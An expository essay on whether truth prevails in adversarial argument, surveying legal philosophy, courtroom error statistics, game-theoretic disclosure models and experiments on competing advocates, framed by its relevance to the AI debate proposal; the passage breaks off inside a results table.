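# Does Truth Win Adversarial Argument? Evidence from Courts, Juries and Fact-Checking

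## The claim that truth wins arguments, and how it can be tested

In adversarial argument, two opposed parties each make the best case they can for their own answer to a question, and someone who knows less about the matter decides between them. English and American courts settle disputes of fact this way. Public controversies work similarly but more loosely, with readers and voters as the judges. Fact-checkers take part in them on the assumption that people who see a false claim beside its refutation will tend to side with the refutation. People defend these practices partly because they think they lead to the truth. If both sides are equally skilled, the argument goes, whoever has the facts right should have the easier case to make.

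Some AI safety researchers want to rely on the same idea. In AI debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a less capable judge, either a person or a weaker model, chooses between them. Proponents intend debate for questions the judge could not check directly, so it depends on the true answer being easier to defend than a false one.

### What Milton, Mill, Holmes and Wigmore claimed

The idea that truth wins arguments is at least as old as Aristotle, who held in *Rhetoric* that true and just things "have a natural tendency to prevail over their opposites". He concluded that when judges decide wrongly, the speakers for the right side are to blame. But he trusted political assemblies more than courts. He thought members of an assembly guard against irrelevant talk because they are deciding about their own interests, while people judging someone else's affairs "surrender themselves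 to the disputants instead of judging between them".

John Milton gave the most famous version of the claim in *Areopagitica*, his 1644 pamphlet against the licensing of books. He wrote that Truth and Falsehood should be left to grapple, and asked, "who ever knew Truth put to the worse, in a free and open encounter?" He added, in a less often quoted qualification, that truth can at first look less plausible than many errors to eyes dimmed by prejudice and custom. If so, truth may need time to win, which is a problem when a verdict is needed quickly. "Free and open" is also a vague condition (Milton himself would not have tolerated Catholicism), and a defender of the claim can always explain a defeat by saying that the encounter was not free enough.

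John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), called the idea that truth always triumphs over persecution a pleasant falsehood that all experience refutes. The Reformation, he wrote, broke out at least twenty times before Luther and was put down. He thought truth's real advantage was that it survives over centuries, because people keep rediscovering it until it reappears in a period tolerant enough for it to take hold. He was also hopeful, in general terms, about argument itself, writing that people can correct their mistakes through discussion and experience, and that wrong opinions "gradually yield to fact and argument". But he thought that for any matter that is not self-evident, ninety-nine people in a hundred are incapable of judging it, and he did not predict that a particular audience would get a particular question right.

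Oliver Wendell Holmes (1919) dissented in *Abrams v. United States* when the US Supreme Court upheld convictions for antiwar leafleting. He wrote that the best test of an idea's truth is its ability to win acceptance "in the competition of the market". Lawyers have since turned the phrase into "the marketplace of ideas" and often read it as Milton's claim restated in commercial terms. Steven Shiffrin points out in *Marketplace of Ideas* that Holmes's claim is narrower, because Holmes did not assert that truth always or even usually emerges. Ho and Schauer (2015), in *Testing the Marketplace of Ideas*, think Holmes probably had in mind rival political programmes, such as socialism and capitalism, and may have believed that for such a programme, being right simply means winning acceptance. If so, no experiment could show that the market had picked the wrong one. The claim most people now mean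 can be tested. It is that open argument finds truths that exist independently of it, and does so better than the alternatives.

The lawyers' version of the claim has a much shorter timescale. John Henry Wigmore, the American authority on evidence law, called cross-examination (the questioning of a witness by the opposing side's lawyer) "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". He supported this by saying that no experienced lawyer has ever doubted it, in a passage that the trial lawyer Lloyd Paul Stryker quotes in *Cross-Examination* (1952). In the same passage, Wigmore conceded that a skilful lawyer may make the truth look like falsehood, but he thought proper control could remedy this abuse. Jules Epstein's *Cross-Examination* (2009) reports that a search for the phrase in a database of American state and federal cases returned 483 hits, the earliest from 1908.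 These hits are good evidence of what judges believe about cross-examination, but they are almost no evidence that the belief is correct.

One of these claims can hold where the other fails, as Mill's own example shows. An Athenian tribunal condemned Socrates for impiety and for corrupting the young, and Mill saw every reason to believe that it honestly found him guilty. Socratic philosophy later spread across the intellectual world, which Mill could count as a success over the centuries, but the verdict was exactly the kind of failure that Wigmore's engine should prevent. Evidence about juries therefore bears directly on Wigmore's claim and only weakly on Mill's, while the reverse is true of evidence from the history of science.

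### Two kinds of trial

In an adversarial procedure, the opposed parties gather and present the evidence, and a neutral judge or jury decides. In an English criminal trial, prosecution and defence choose their own witnesses. A lawyer first questions their own witness, then the opposing lawyer cross-examines, and each may question the witness again about whatever the other has brought up. By tradition, as the barrister Leslie Thomas (2023) explains in *Which is better*, a lawyer who wants the jury to disbelieve a witness must first challenge the witness's evidence in cross-examination, and cannot wait until the closing speech to do so. The judge enforces the rules of evidence and otherwise acts as an umpire. The jury, which does no investigating itself, then decides what happened. The fact-finder is whoever makes that decision, whether a juror, a whole jury, a judge sitting alone or a volunteer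 in an experiment.

In an inquisitorial procedure, the judge directs the gathering of evidence and the questioning. France is the usual example, though such systems vary widely and the French one has changed considerably. The police investigate under the supervision of a prosecutor, the *procureur*, who also holds judicial status, and their findings go into a file. At the trial, the judge leads the questioning of the accused and the witnesses. In the older French practice that Stryker describes, the parties had to put their own questions through the judge. The Victorian jurist James Fitzjames Stephen compared this to fighting by telling a proxy where to strike. The *procureur*'s supervision of the police can be thin. Jacqueline Hodgson, whose fieldwork in France Thomas quotes, found that the *procureur* stayed in her office, oversaw tens of cases at once and reviewed the file after the event.

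The two camps disagree about how self-interest affects evidence. Stephen thought that a judge who takes a leading part in the fight can no longer weigh the evidence fairly, so the attacking is best left to the parties. The Australian judge Ray Finkelstein, also quoted by Thomas, argues that parties with something to win will routinely discredit true testimony, withhold material facts and exploit an incompetent opponent. John Langbein, the historian of the English criminal trial, called the two-party system a "poor proxy for truth-seeking". Thomas suspects that the choice of system matters less than either camp supposes, since police officers, judges and lay people are all bad at telling who is lying.

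Statistics from working courts do little to settle this. Richard Lomax, in a report for the charity Toynbee Hall, lists higher conviction rates as one merit of inquisitorial trials, arguing that those systems start fewer weak cases. He may be right, but a higher conviction rate could also mean that more innocent people go to prison, and we can't tell which without knowing who was guilty.

### Three ways to learn the right answer

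That missing fact is the ground truth, meaning the correct answer known independently of the argument and its outcome. Courts seldom have it. The law professor Samuel Gross and three co-authors explained why in an abstract that the American Judges Association reprinted in *False Conviction & The Death Penalty* (2014). They wrote that there is no systematic way to check whether a conviction is accurate, and that if there were, the errors would not occur in the first place. Gross and O'Brien add, in an article on the study of wrongful convictions, that beyond the overall error rate, nobody knows which sorts of cases the errors occur in, why they happen or how best to prevent them.

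The effect of truth is no easier to measure in everyday life. Ho and Schauer give the example of a man who says he won the Congressional Medal of Honor. To measure how much the truth of his statement affects whether people believe it, a researcher would have to vary whether it is true while keeping the man the same, but real medal winners differ from impostors in other ways. Audiences also respond to much besides truth. For example, a speaker's confidence strongly affects whether people believe a statement, but it is a poor guide to whether the statement is true.

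Researchers can get round the problem by using cases where they already know the answer. They invent a case and decide what happened, or pick a question with a known answer, and then let people argue about it. In a mock jury study, people judge a simulated case whose features the researchers vary, so the same witness can be honest in one version and lying in another. *Adversarial or Inquisitorial* (Crombag, 2003) recounts how John Thibaut and Laurens Walker used experiments in the 1970s to compare the two kinds of procedure, and claimed from the results that the adversarial kind was better at establishing facts. The weakness of this method is that the experimenter also chooses how hard the case is and what evidence exists. An experiment lasting an afternoon can also show people believing false claims but miss how they adapt later. Ho and Schauer point out that if false claims about winning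 medals multiplied, people would grow more sceptical and somebody might build a public register of winners.

Another way to check verdicts is to wait for better evidence. A laboratory can test DNA from an old crime long after the trial and sometimes show that the convicted person did not leave it. Exonerations, whether based on DNA or other evidence, come from real trials with real stakes, but they are a skewed sample because the evidence must have survived and someone must have looked for it. Gross, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death* (2014), tried to correct for differences in how closely cases are examined. Death-row prisoners' cases get unusual scrutiny, which drops sharply once a court resentences them to life imprisonment, as happens to most. Using survival analysis, a method common in medical trials, they estimated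 that at least 4.1 percent of people sentenced to death in the United States would be exonerated if all of them stayed under that sentence indefinitely. Even a perfect estimate of false convictions would not measure how often guilty people go free.

The remaining route needs no ground truth for any single case. Let two fact-finders decide the same cases separately, say a jury and the judge presiding over it, who notes down what verdict he or she would have given. When one convicts and the other acquits, exactly one of them is wrong. Write *d* for the share of cases in which they disagree, *b* for the share in which both are wrong, and *e*₁ and *e*₂ for their error rates. Then

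*e*₁ + *e*₂ = *d* + 2*b*.

If they disagree in 20 percent of cases (an invented figure), their average error rate is at least 10 percent. If they are also both wrong in another 5 percent, it is 15 percent. Their disagreements do not reveal *b*, the share of cases in which both are wrong. Two people who have listened to the same convincing liar will often make the same mistake, so any estimate of accuracy, including the statistician Bruce Spencer's estimate for American juries, needs an assumption about shared errors.

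### Truth advantage, and what to compare it with

With ground truth in hand, one still has to decide what to measure. The quantity closest to the classic claim is the truth advantage: how much more often a position wins when it is true than when it is false, with equally able advocates. For the position "the defendant is guilty", it is

P(conviction | guilty) − P(conviction | innocent).

The test includes the condition about advocates because of Aristotle's excuse. If the better lawyer happened to argue the true side, the result would reflect the lawyer's skill rather than any advantage of truth.

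Truth advantage differs from accuracy, which is the share of all cases decided correctly. If nine defendants in ten are guilty, a jury that convicts everyone is right 90 percent of the time, but its truth advantage is zero because guilt made no difference to its verdicts. When each answer to a yes-or-no question is right half the time and the judge errs equally often in both directions, the truth advantage is twice the accuracy, minus one. An accuracy of 60 percent then means an advantage of 20 percentage points.

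A positive truth advantage does not establish that the argument helped. That depends on how the judge would have done otherwise, and writers on the subject often confuse three comparisons. The first compares the judge's accuracy with chance, which shows only whether the final decisions carry some information about the truth. The second compares it with the same judge's accuracy when deciding alone, which shows whether hearing the argument helped. The result depends heavily on what the judge has to work with when alone, because it is easier to improve on a judge who has only the question than on one who has read the whole file. The third compares hearing two opposed advocates with hearing one. This isolates the opponent's contribution, which is what most interests defenders of adversarial procedure, but it does not show whether the judge should have listened to any advocate at all.

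An invented example shows how widely the answers can differ. A collector must judge whether each of 100 paintings is genuine, and half are forgeries. From the brushwork alone, she gets 70 right. Then two equally skilled dealers argue over each painting, one for "genuine" and one for "forged". Their vivid stories about former owners are only slightly more convincing on the true side, but she starts to trust the stories over her own judgment of the brushwork. The dealers correct 12 of her 30 mistakes and talk her out of 22 of her 70 correct answers, which leaves her with 60 right. Finally, she hears a single dealer, whose side is chosen by coin toss for each painting. She gets 45 right of the 50 paintings on which he argues for the truth, and 10 of the 50 on which he argues against it.

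| How the collector decides | Correct out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Tossing a coin | 50 |
| Hearing one dealer, assigned at random | 55 |
| Hearing two opposed dealers | 60 |
| Looking at the painting herself | 70 |

Truth has a 20-point advantage in the two-sided argument. She does better after hearing both dealers than she would by chance or after hearing only one, but she would have done better still after hearing neither. An experiment that left out the bottom row could not detect this.

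## When opposed advocates should reveal the truth, in theory

Economists have used game theory to work out conditions under which the side with the truth should win. In a persuasion game, parties who know the facts and care about the outcome choose what to show a decision-maker who does not know the facts. Most of these models assume verifiable evidence, which a party can withhold but not fake, because the decision-maker can check it. A signed contract comes close to this. Each party may still disclose selectively, showing only the evidence that favours its own side. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) examined the conventional wisdom that competition between such parties brings out everything relevant, and concluded that competition is sometimes unnecessary and sometimes not enough.

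### One party and a sceptical judge

Suppose a builder sues a client over extra work. The client owes £1,000, £2,000, £3,000 or £4,000, and the judge thinks each amount is equally likely. The builder has a timesheet that proves the amount, and he can hand it over or keep it to himself. For now, the client does not appear in court.

The judge might begin by treating silence as uninformative and awarding the average, £2,500. But a builder with a claim to £3,000 or £4,000 does better by producing the timesheet, so only builders with smaller claims keep quiet. A judge who realises this will award £1,500 after silence. Now the builder with a claim to £2,000 produces his timesheet too, and only the builder with a claim to £1,000 has a reason to keep quiet. So the judge awards £1,000 to a silent builder and gets every case right. Economists call this unravelling, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News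 and Bad News*, gave an early version of it with a seller and a sceptical buyer. The same scepticism works for partial disclosure. If the builder proves only that the debt is at least £2,000, the judge awards £2,000, because a builder who could prove more would have done so.

This worked without an opponent, but only because the judge knew that the builder wanted a larger award and had the timesheet, and knew which facts might matter. A judge who has never heard of trade discounts cannot hold the builder's silence about a discount against him. Milgrom and Roberts therefore limit the result to a strategically sophisticated decision-maker who is well informed about the relevant variables and the party's preferences. *Strategic Argumentation* considers the case where the decision-maker does not know an expert's bias, and why a biased expert might volunteer unfavourable information. Admitting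 a few weak points may make the expert seem impartial.

### Two parties and a naive judge

A naive judge takes the evidence at face value and draws no conclusion from silence. A builder who is owed £1,000 can exploit this by saying nothing and collecting £2,500. But suppose the client also brings a copy of the timesheet. The client will show it if the debt is £1,000 or £2,000, and the builder will show it if the debt is £3,000 or £4,000. The judge again gets every case right, this time without having to infer anything from silence.

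The argument also holds when the evidence is more than a single document. Suppose the judge is about to award the wrong sum. It is either too high or too low, so one party would prefer the right sum and can get it by disclosing everything it knows. The judge therefore can't end up awarding the wrong sum as long as both parties are paying attention. The opponent also makes up for the judge's ignorance of the trade, since a client who negotiated a discount will mention it.

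In this idealised court the truth advantage is as large as it can be. But the argument shows only that the judge will reach the full-information decision, the one they would make after seeing everything the parties hold between them. That decision can still be wrong if both parties are mistaken about what happened. The argument also relies on four assumptions, and the builder's case shows what goes wrong without each of them.

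- Nobody can fake the evidence. If the builder can forge timesheets, one that shows £4,000 no longer rules out a debt of £1,000. The client can forge one too, which leaves the naive judge with two documents and no way to choose.
- At least one party knows each relevant fact and can prove it. If the builder lost the timesheet and the client never had a copy, nobody can correct the naive judge's guess of £2,500. A sceptical judge does no better, because he mistakes an honest loss for concealment.
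- Someone who can prove the fact gains by doing so. Suppose the two had agreed on cash to avoid tax, and the timesheet records that as well. Both may prefer a wrong award to a visit from the tax office.
- The judge understands the evidence. If the timesheet lists materials that the judge can't price, producing it need not lead to the right award, and the party with the weaker case can suggest a convenient price.

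Rivals can both gain by hiding the same fact. Two drug companies competing for a patient will expose the flaws in each other's pills, but neither wants to prove that the patient needs no pill. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is generally not enough to reveal the truth to an unsophisticated or poorly informed decision-maker, unless the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Litigants fighting over a sum of money usually meet that condition, but it is much less clear that the two loudest sides in a public controversy do.

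### What a judge should make of silence

Unravelling works because the judge knows that the silent party has the evidence. In *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, Shin (1994) considered an arbitrator who can check what the parties submit but not how much they know. Shin observed that the unravelling argument then has no force, since a party that claims to have no records may be telling the truth.

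Silence can still be informative if one side is more likely to have proof than the other. Suppose 100 patients bring injury claims against a hospital, and the hospital was at fault in half of the cases. Where it was at fault, the patient can prove it 50 percent of the time. Where it was not, the hospital can prove that 90 percent of the time, because it keeps the records. Neither side has proof in 30 cases, and the hospital was at fault in 25 of them. The judge should therefore find for the patient when neither side offers proof, and will be wrong in only 5 of the 100 cases.

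A neutral investigator with the average of the two parties' chances would find proof of what happened 70 percent of the time. In the other 30 of every 100 cases, he would learn nothing about who was at fault and would have to guess, getting 15 wrong. In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin (1998) similarly concluded that the adversarial procedure is strictly superior even when the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the parties. He attributed the advantage to the burden of proof, the rule about who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. A judge who places that burden well can get information from a contest that seems to have produced none.

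The hospital example also shows how fragile this is. If the judge puts the burden on the patient, he is wrong in 25 cases out of 100 and would have done better to send the investigator. If both sides are equally likely to have proof, silence favours neither and the two procedures do equally well in this simplified version. So the judge needs a good idea of which side should have the evidence, which is easy enough with hospital records and harder with a private conversation. He could let the other side question the silent party about what it is holding back, but Fluet and Lanzi, in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, find in their model that this makes decisions worse without appropriate safeguards.

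### Why partisans search harder

The arguments so far assume that each party either has evidence or doesn't, but in practice someone has to look for it. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) uses this to make a separate argument for advocates. Its decision-maker hires people to investigate but can pay them only according to the decision that follows, because it is easier to write a contract about a decision than about the quality of evidence. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates the argument in a simple form. There may be evidence for a change in one direction, for a change in the other, for both or for neither. When the decision-maker has evidence for both or neither, the right choice is to leave things as they are. An investigator who works hard and finds evidence on both sides is therefore paid the same as one who didn't look.

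A hypothetical example illustrates the expense. A town is deciding whether to widen a road, close it or leave it alone. Looking for evidence on either side costs £1,000 in effort and succeeds 40 percent of the time. If the town hires one advocate for widening and another for closing, each wins when only they find evidence, which happens 24 percent of the time. A prize of about £4,170 for winning just covers each advocate's effort on average, so the town expects to pay £2,000 in all.

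Now suppose the town hires a single neutral investigator and pays her a prize for a change in either direction. If she looks into one side only, she earns the prize 40 percent of the time. If she looks into both, she earns it 48 percent of the time, since the second search may cancel out the first. The prize has to be £12,500 to make the extra 8 percentage points worth £1,000 of effort, so the town expects to pay £6,000 for the same work. If each search succeeded half the time or more, the second would not improve her chances, and no reward based on the decision would get her to do both.

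This result is about pay, and it may not apply to an investigator motivated by professional pride or a watchful boss. But it may not depend entirely on crude contracts. *Partisan Advocates*, a later extension, also covers contracts that reward information as well as decisions, and reports that partisan agents are cheaper to hire than impartial ones. The incentive can also come from opinion rather than money. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2008) model advisers who want the same thing as the decision-maker but start with different beliefs about the facts. An adviser who disagrees more has a stronger incentive to gather information but reveals less of it. Che and Kartik find that the decision-maker does best to choose an adviser with at least some difference of opinion.

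Advocates can also discourage each other. If the advocate for widening finds good evidence early, the other can at best keep the road as it is. The scheme above pays nothing for that outcome, so the second advocate stops looking. Beniers and colleagues show that the town can prevent this by also paying for the status quo, which means overpaying, or by letting one advocate finish before the other starts. Taking turns lets the town fit the second advocate's reward to what the first found, but it takes longer or leaves less time for each search. Private parties also have to pay for their own searches. Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, calculate that the adversarial procedure always achieves a given level of justice at a lower social cost. They add that the inquisitorial procedure may still be better, because the state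 controls how much it spends, while adversarial investigation depends mainly on what individuals can afford.

### When each side shows only its best evidence

One timesheet settles the builder's case, but many disputes depend on evidence that varies from item to item, such as the prices of comparable houses. Each side can gather many items and show only the most favourable. In *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, Froeb and Kobayashi (1996) modelled a jury that naively treats the items it sees as a random sample and also brings its own prejudices into court. The jury still reaches the full-information decision, provided that both litigants choose to produce evidence. Froeb and Kobayashi suggested that critics of juries may have overstated the importance of jurors' biases and rules of thumb.

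Two opposing distortions can cancel out. Suppose that each piece of evidence is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and that the right answer is the average, 0.5. The plaintiff wants a high estimate and shows only her highest number, while the defendant shows only his lowest. The jury takes the midpoint. The highest of *n* such numbers is *n*/(*n* + 1) on average, and the lowest is 1/(*n* + 1). If each side draws 9 numbers, the jury sees 0.9 and 0.1 on average, so its estimate averages 0.5, the right answer, even though neither number is typical of the evidence.

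The jury's estimate is also reasonably precise. It typically misses by about 0.064 (the standard deviation), compared with 0.068 for a neutral investigator who averages all 18 numbers. The jury does this well largely because the evidence is evenly spread. If the numbers followed a bell curve, the investigator's average would be much more precise than the midpoint of two extremes. In *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, Kobayashi and Froeb (2000) compared a similar pair of estimators, one based on each side's most favourable evidence and the other on the sample average, and found that neither regime dominates the other.

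The cancelling also requires both sides to put in roughly equal effort. If the plaintiff draws 19 numbers and the defendant only 4, the jury sees 0.95 and 0.2 on average, and its estimate averages 0.575, even though no one has lied and every exhibit is genuine. A jury that knew how many numbers each side had drawn could subtract the extra 0.075, but a party that has drawn many has no reason to say so. Unequal effort matters less when both sides have plenty to choose from. With 99 draws against 19, the plaintiff still has about five times as many, but the estimate averages only 0.52.

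Equal effort does not always help either, and more searching by both sides can leave a naive jury further from the truth. If every number is squared before the parties draw, low values become more common and the true average falls to 0.333. With 9 draws each, the jury's estimate averages about 0.418. It drifts towards 0.5 as both sides search further, because the two best exhibits get closer to 1 and 0 however the values in between are distributed.

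### Exaggeration and cheap talk

A party with unforgeable proof may still withhold it if presenting it costs more than the party would gain. *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2011) begins with a dispute over damages in which both parties know the true figure and testifying has a fixed cost. If the judge expects damages of £10,000 and testimony costs £2,000, the plaintiff testifies only when the true figure is at least £12,000, and the defendant only when it is £8,000 or less. In between, neither testifies and the judge awards £10,000. The parties never both testify, because once one has proved the figure, the other would gain nothing by paying to prove it again.

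Emons and Fluet then let the parties inflate their testimony, at a cost that rises with the size of the distortion. An expert witness, for example, may charge more to stretch the truth further. The pattern of who testifies stays much the same, but whoever does testify now exaggerates, and the judge, who expects this, marks the claim down. Emons and Fluet (2009) give a formula for an earlier version of the model, in which an exaggeration costs half its square. If *μ* is the damages the judge expects, *γ* the fixed cost of testifying and *c* the plaintiff's claim, then the true figure *x*, which is also what the judge awards, is

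*x* = *c* − 1 + exp(−(*c* − *μ* − *γ*)).

With the figures above, a claim of £13,000 leads to an award of about £12,400, and a claim of £15,000 to one of about £14,050. The exaggeration never exceeds £1,000, because beyond that, exaggerating further would cost the plaintiff more than it could add to the award. The judge gets the right answer in these cases, but only after the plaintiff has spent money on misleading him. The judge also has to know what lying costs. If the plaintiff has found a cheaper expert than the judge assumes, the judge will reduce the claim by too little.

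An inquisitorial judge decides in advance whether to hear neither party, one or both. When exaggeration is not too expensive overall, he does better than the adversarial procedure if he cares very little about accuracy, since he can refuse all testimony, or if he cares a great deal, since he can insist on it. The adversarial procedure does better in between, because the parties come forward only when the judge's guess would be far off. But if the parties spend heavily on exaggeration and testifying otherwise costs little, the inquisitorial judge does better however much he cares about accuracy. He orders both parties to testify and averages their claims, so each claim counts for less and each party has less reason to inflate it.

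Economists call claims cheap talk when the judge can't check them and lying is no harder or riskier than telling the truth. Under these conditions, a plaintiff who always wants more money and a defendant who always wants to pay less will make the same claims in a strong case as in a weak one. A dishonest plaintiff can say anything an honest one can, with the same effect on the judge. Hearing the defendant as well doesn't help, because the judge learns only that the two sides disagree. On average, then, the award can't depend on who is right, and the truth advantage is zero.

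Cheap talk is more promising when what the speakers want depends on the truth. One adviser might want a decision slightly higher than the right one and another might want one slightly lower, but neither would want a decision that is far off. *Strategic Communication Games* identifies models in which such advisers, speaking in turn, can convey everything they know. In one two-dimensional version, this is possible only if their biases are opposed. However, these advisers share some interest in accuracy, unlike litigants fighting over a fixed sum.

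### Rival readings of the same evidence

Sometimes the parties have already exchanged all their evidence and disagree about what it means. In a merger trial, for instance, each side may hire an economist to model prices after the merger, and a tribunal that could not have built either model has to choose between them. *Adversarial Decision-Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) treats the court's task as a choice between two statistical models of the evidence. Each model has a likelihood, the probability of seeing that evidence if the model is correct, and the court tries to pick the model with the higher likelihood.

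If the court can rank likelihoods perfectly, both sides propose the same reading, the one that fits best. A plaintiff who strays from it in search of higher damages loses to any defendant who stays closer. This resembles the builder's case, with a better reading in place of a hidden document. But if the court makes mistakes, straying can pay. Write *L*ₚ and *L*ᵈ for the likelihoods of the plaintiff's and the defendant's readings. In the model the plaintiff wins with probability

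*L*ₚ^λ / (*L*ₚ^λ + *L*ᵈ^λ),

where λ stands for the court's discernment. At λ = 0 the court is tossing a coin, and as λ grows it approaches perfection.

Suppose that λ = 1 and the best reading implies damages of £100,000 (the figures are again invented). The defendant proposes that amount. The plaintiff proposes £160,000, based on a reading half as likely, and wins a third of the time, so the average award is £120,000. The defendant will also want to depart from the best reading in his own favour, but he may have less room to do so. If he does best by proposing £80,000, based on a reading 70 percent as likely as the best one, the average award is still about £113,000. Froeb and colleagues show that when the likelihoods are lopsided like this, the bias favours the side with the less likely and more extreme reading.

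In their model, the bias disappears as the court gets better at telling the readings apart or as the amount of evidence grows. More evidence helps because likelihoods multiply. A reading that fits each of 20 independent items only 90 percent as well as its rival is about 12 percent as likely overall. With λ = 1, the court chooses that reading in about one case in nine, compared with nearly half the time if there were only one item. A court that cannot tell the readings apart chooses at random, however much evidence the parties bring.

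## Laboratory tests of competing advocates

The models in the last section assume that everyone reasons carefully about everyone else's motives. To see how ordinary people manage, researchers have paid volunteers to act as advocates in disputes where the researchers control the facts and often know the right answer. Having an opposing advocate helps the judge a great deal in some of these experiments and hardly at all in others.

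### Mock lawyers in the 1970s

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker ran a series of such experiments at the University of North Carolina. In 1972, they and their student Allan Lind tested the legal philosopher Lon Fuller's claim that hearing two opposed presentations protects a decision-maker from prejudging the case. Some participants heard the facts from two people, one for each side, and others heard them from one person. The beliefs participants had formed beforehand affected their decisions less when two people presented the facts.

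This result concerns prejudice, and it applies to accuracy only if the prejudice was wrong. The single presenter also did not represent an inquisitorial trial well. In *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, a response to the experiment, Damaska described how a Continental judge reads the file, then lets each witness tell the story before asking questions, some of them to test credibility. One person presenting facts to a listener leaves out most of this, including the file, which might create the early impression that worried Fuller. Damaska added that who collects the evidence and who decides which facts are in dispute matter far more than how anyone presents the evidence at trial.

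The same team had already studied how lawyers collect evidence. In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) had 104 first-year law students act as lawyers in the case of a man who stabbed a friend with a piece of glass during a tavern fight and claimed self-defence. The students could buy facts in five rounds, at a price that rose with each purchase, and then chose which ones to pass on to the judge. Half were partisans, whose pay depended partly on winning. The other half were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. The researchers also set the share of facts favouring each student's side at 25, 50 or 75 percent.

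Partisans searched harder than neutral students only when most of the facts were against them. With 25 percent in their favour, they bought about 26 facts on average, compared with about 20 for the neutral students. When 50 or 75 percent were in their favour, Lind and colleagues found no significant difference. The partisans then passed on almost nothing that hurt their own side, while the neutral students passed on roughly the mix they had found. Partisans were slightly less one-sided when they believed their opponent was also a partisan.

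The extra diligence can make the weak side look stronger than it is. In the fully adversarial condition, students with the weak side bought 27.5 facts on average, of which about 7 would have been favourable, and students with the strong side bought 17, of which about 13 would have been. If each student passes on only the favourable facts, 35 percent of what the judge hears supports the weak side, although only 25 percent of the facts do. Had both sides searched equally hard, their omissions would have cancelled out and left the balance at 25 percent. This is the problem of unequal searching from the last section, except that here the weak side causes it. The distortion may still be worth accepting when the first facts found are misleading, because then someone has a reason to keep looking. However, these averages come from groups of only eight students each.

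Thibaut and Walker credited adversarial procedure with better fact-finding and less bias. According to Crombag, they also found that participants always preferred it, whichever system they had grown up with. This preference may be a good reason to offer people adversarial trials, but it is not evidence that the trials are accurate, since people may simply like having someone on their side.

### Hidden facts and knowing what to ask

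In the tavern case, anyone could buy damaging facts from the experimenter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (2000), Block, Parker and colleagues studied disputes in which one party held the damaging fact and wanted to keep it hidden. Mr Right ought to win, and Mr Wrong knew something that would discredit his own claim. In the adversarial version, the two parties alone gathered and presented facts, and a referee said nothing until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee ran the inquiry and the parties were only witnesses.

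When only Mr Wrong knew about the discrediting fact, the inquisitorial procedure revealed it more often and led to more accurate decisions, but when Mr Right had a clue about what it was, the adversarial procedure did better on both measures.

The likely explanation is that control over the questions helps most when the questioner knows what to ask. Without a clue, Mr Right wants to expose his opponent but doesn't know where to start. The referee also starts with no clue, but he can question both men, compare their accounts and follow up whatever seems odd to him, and he is the one who has to be satisfied. With a clue, Mr Right can go straight to the weak point, whereas in the inquisitorial version he can only hope that the referee takes it up. A direct question was also hard to dodge, because a party caught falsifying or embellishing his evidence forfeited everything he might have earned.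 For competition to work, the opponent therefore needed some idea of what the other side was hiding, though he didn't need to hold the proof himself.

In some cases, the decisive fact stayed hidden. *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making in the Absence of Successful Fact Finding* (Block and Parker, 2000; later version 2004) used these cases to test Shin's argument that a judge can learn from missing proof by asking which side should have had it. The participants did not reason that way. The inquisitorial referees were more accurate, contrary to Shin's prediction, and the adversarial referees were more inclined to split the money equally. An equal split limits the size of a referee's error, but it also gives Mr Wrong half of what he asked for.

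### One expert paid for right answers, one for wrong

In *Nothing But the Truth?* (2008), the political scientists Cheryl Boudreau and Mathew McCubbins simplified the contest further. Their experiments, with 324 students, used two-choice maths problems from the SAT, the American college admissions test. Participants had 60 seconds for each problem. They gained 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one and could leave a problem blank. A control group worked alone. In the other groups, the experimenter picked two participants at random before each problem, showed them the correct answer and asked each to announce "a" or "b" to the rest.

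One of the two experts gained 50 cents for each participant who then answered correctly and lost 50 cents for each who answered wrongly. The other expert's gains and losses were reversed. Everybody knew these terms, but the participants did not know which expert gained from correct answers. The experts stayed anonymous, and the experimenter drew a new pair for each problem so that nobody could build a reputation.

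This is cheap talk between strictly opposed parties, so in theory the participants should ignore both experts and do as well as they would have alone. Boudreau and McCubbins's accounts of what happened seem to conflict. They write in their abstract that competition improved decisions, but in their results section that competition by itself tends not to help.

Boudreau and McCubbins's regressions show how both can be true. Participants who heard the two experts earned about 5.6 cents more per problem than the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Their estimated chance of a correct answer rose by 14 percentage points, with a margin of error from just below zero to 28. Nearly all of the gain came from problems on which both experts told the truth and so agreed. Two true statements raised the chance of a correct answer by 37 points, while on the remaining problems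 participants did not do significantly better than people working alone.

The participants seem to have assumed that two experts who agreed must be right. This rule worked well because both experts lied on the same problem only twice, although a strict game theorist would see no basis for it. It is less clear why an expert paid for wrong answers would ever give the right one. An expert who expects the audience to ignore him loses nothing by being honest, and some people dislike lying even when it pays.

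### Penalties, checks and reasons

In other versions, Boudreau and McCubbins fined the experts for lying, checked their statements or let them argue. A check replaced any false statement with the correct answer before the participants heard it. *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins 2009), a second article on the same experiments, divides the problems into easy ones, which more than half of the control group got right, and hard ones, which fewer than half did. The table combines the main results of both articles. An asterisk marks a change too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

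| Condition | Experts telling the truth, compared with bare statements (points) | Correct answers, compared with working alone (points) | Earnings per easy problem (cents) | Earnings per hard problem (cents) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working alone | – | – | 29 | 2 |
| Bare statements | – | +14* | 25 | 13 |
| $1 fine for lying | +41 | +51 | 44 | 36 |
| $5 fine | +45 | +50 | 50 | 34 |
| $15 fine | +44 | +56 | 53 | 40 |
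| 50% chance of a check | +5* | +23 | 50 | −9 |
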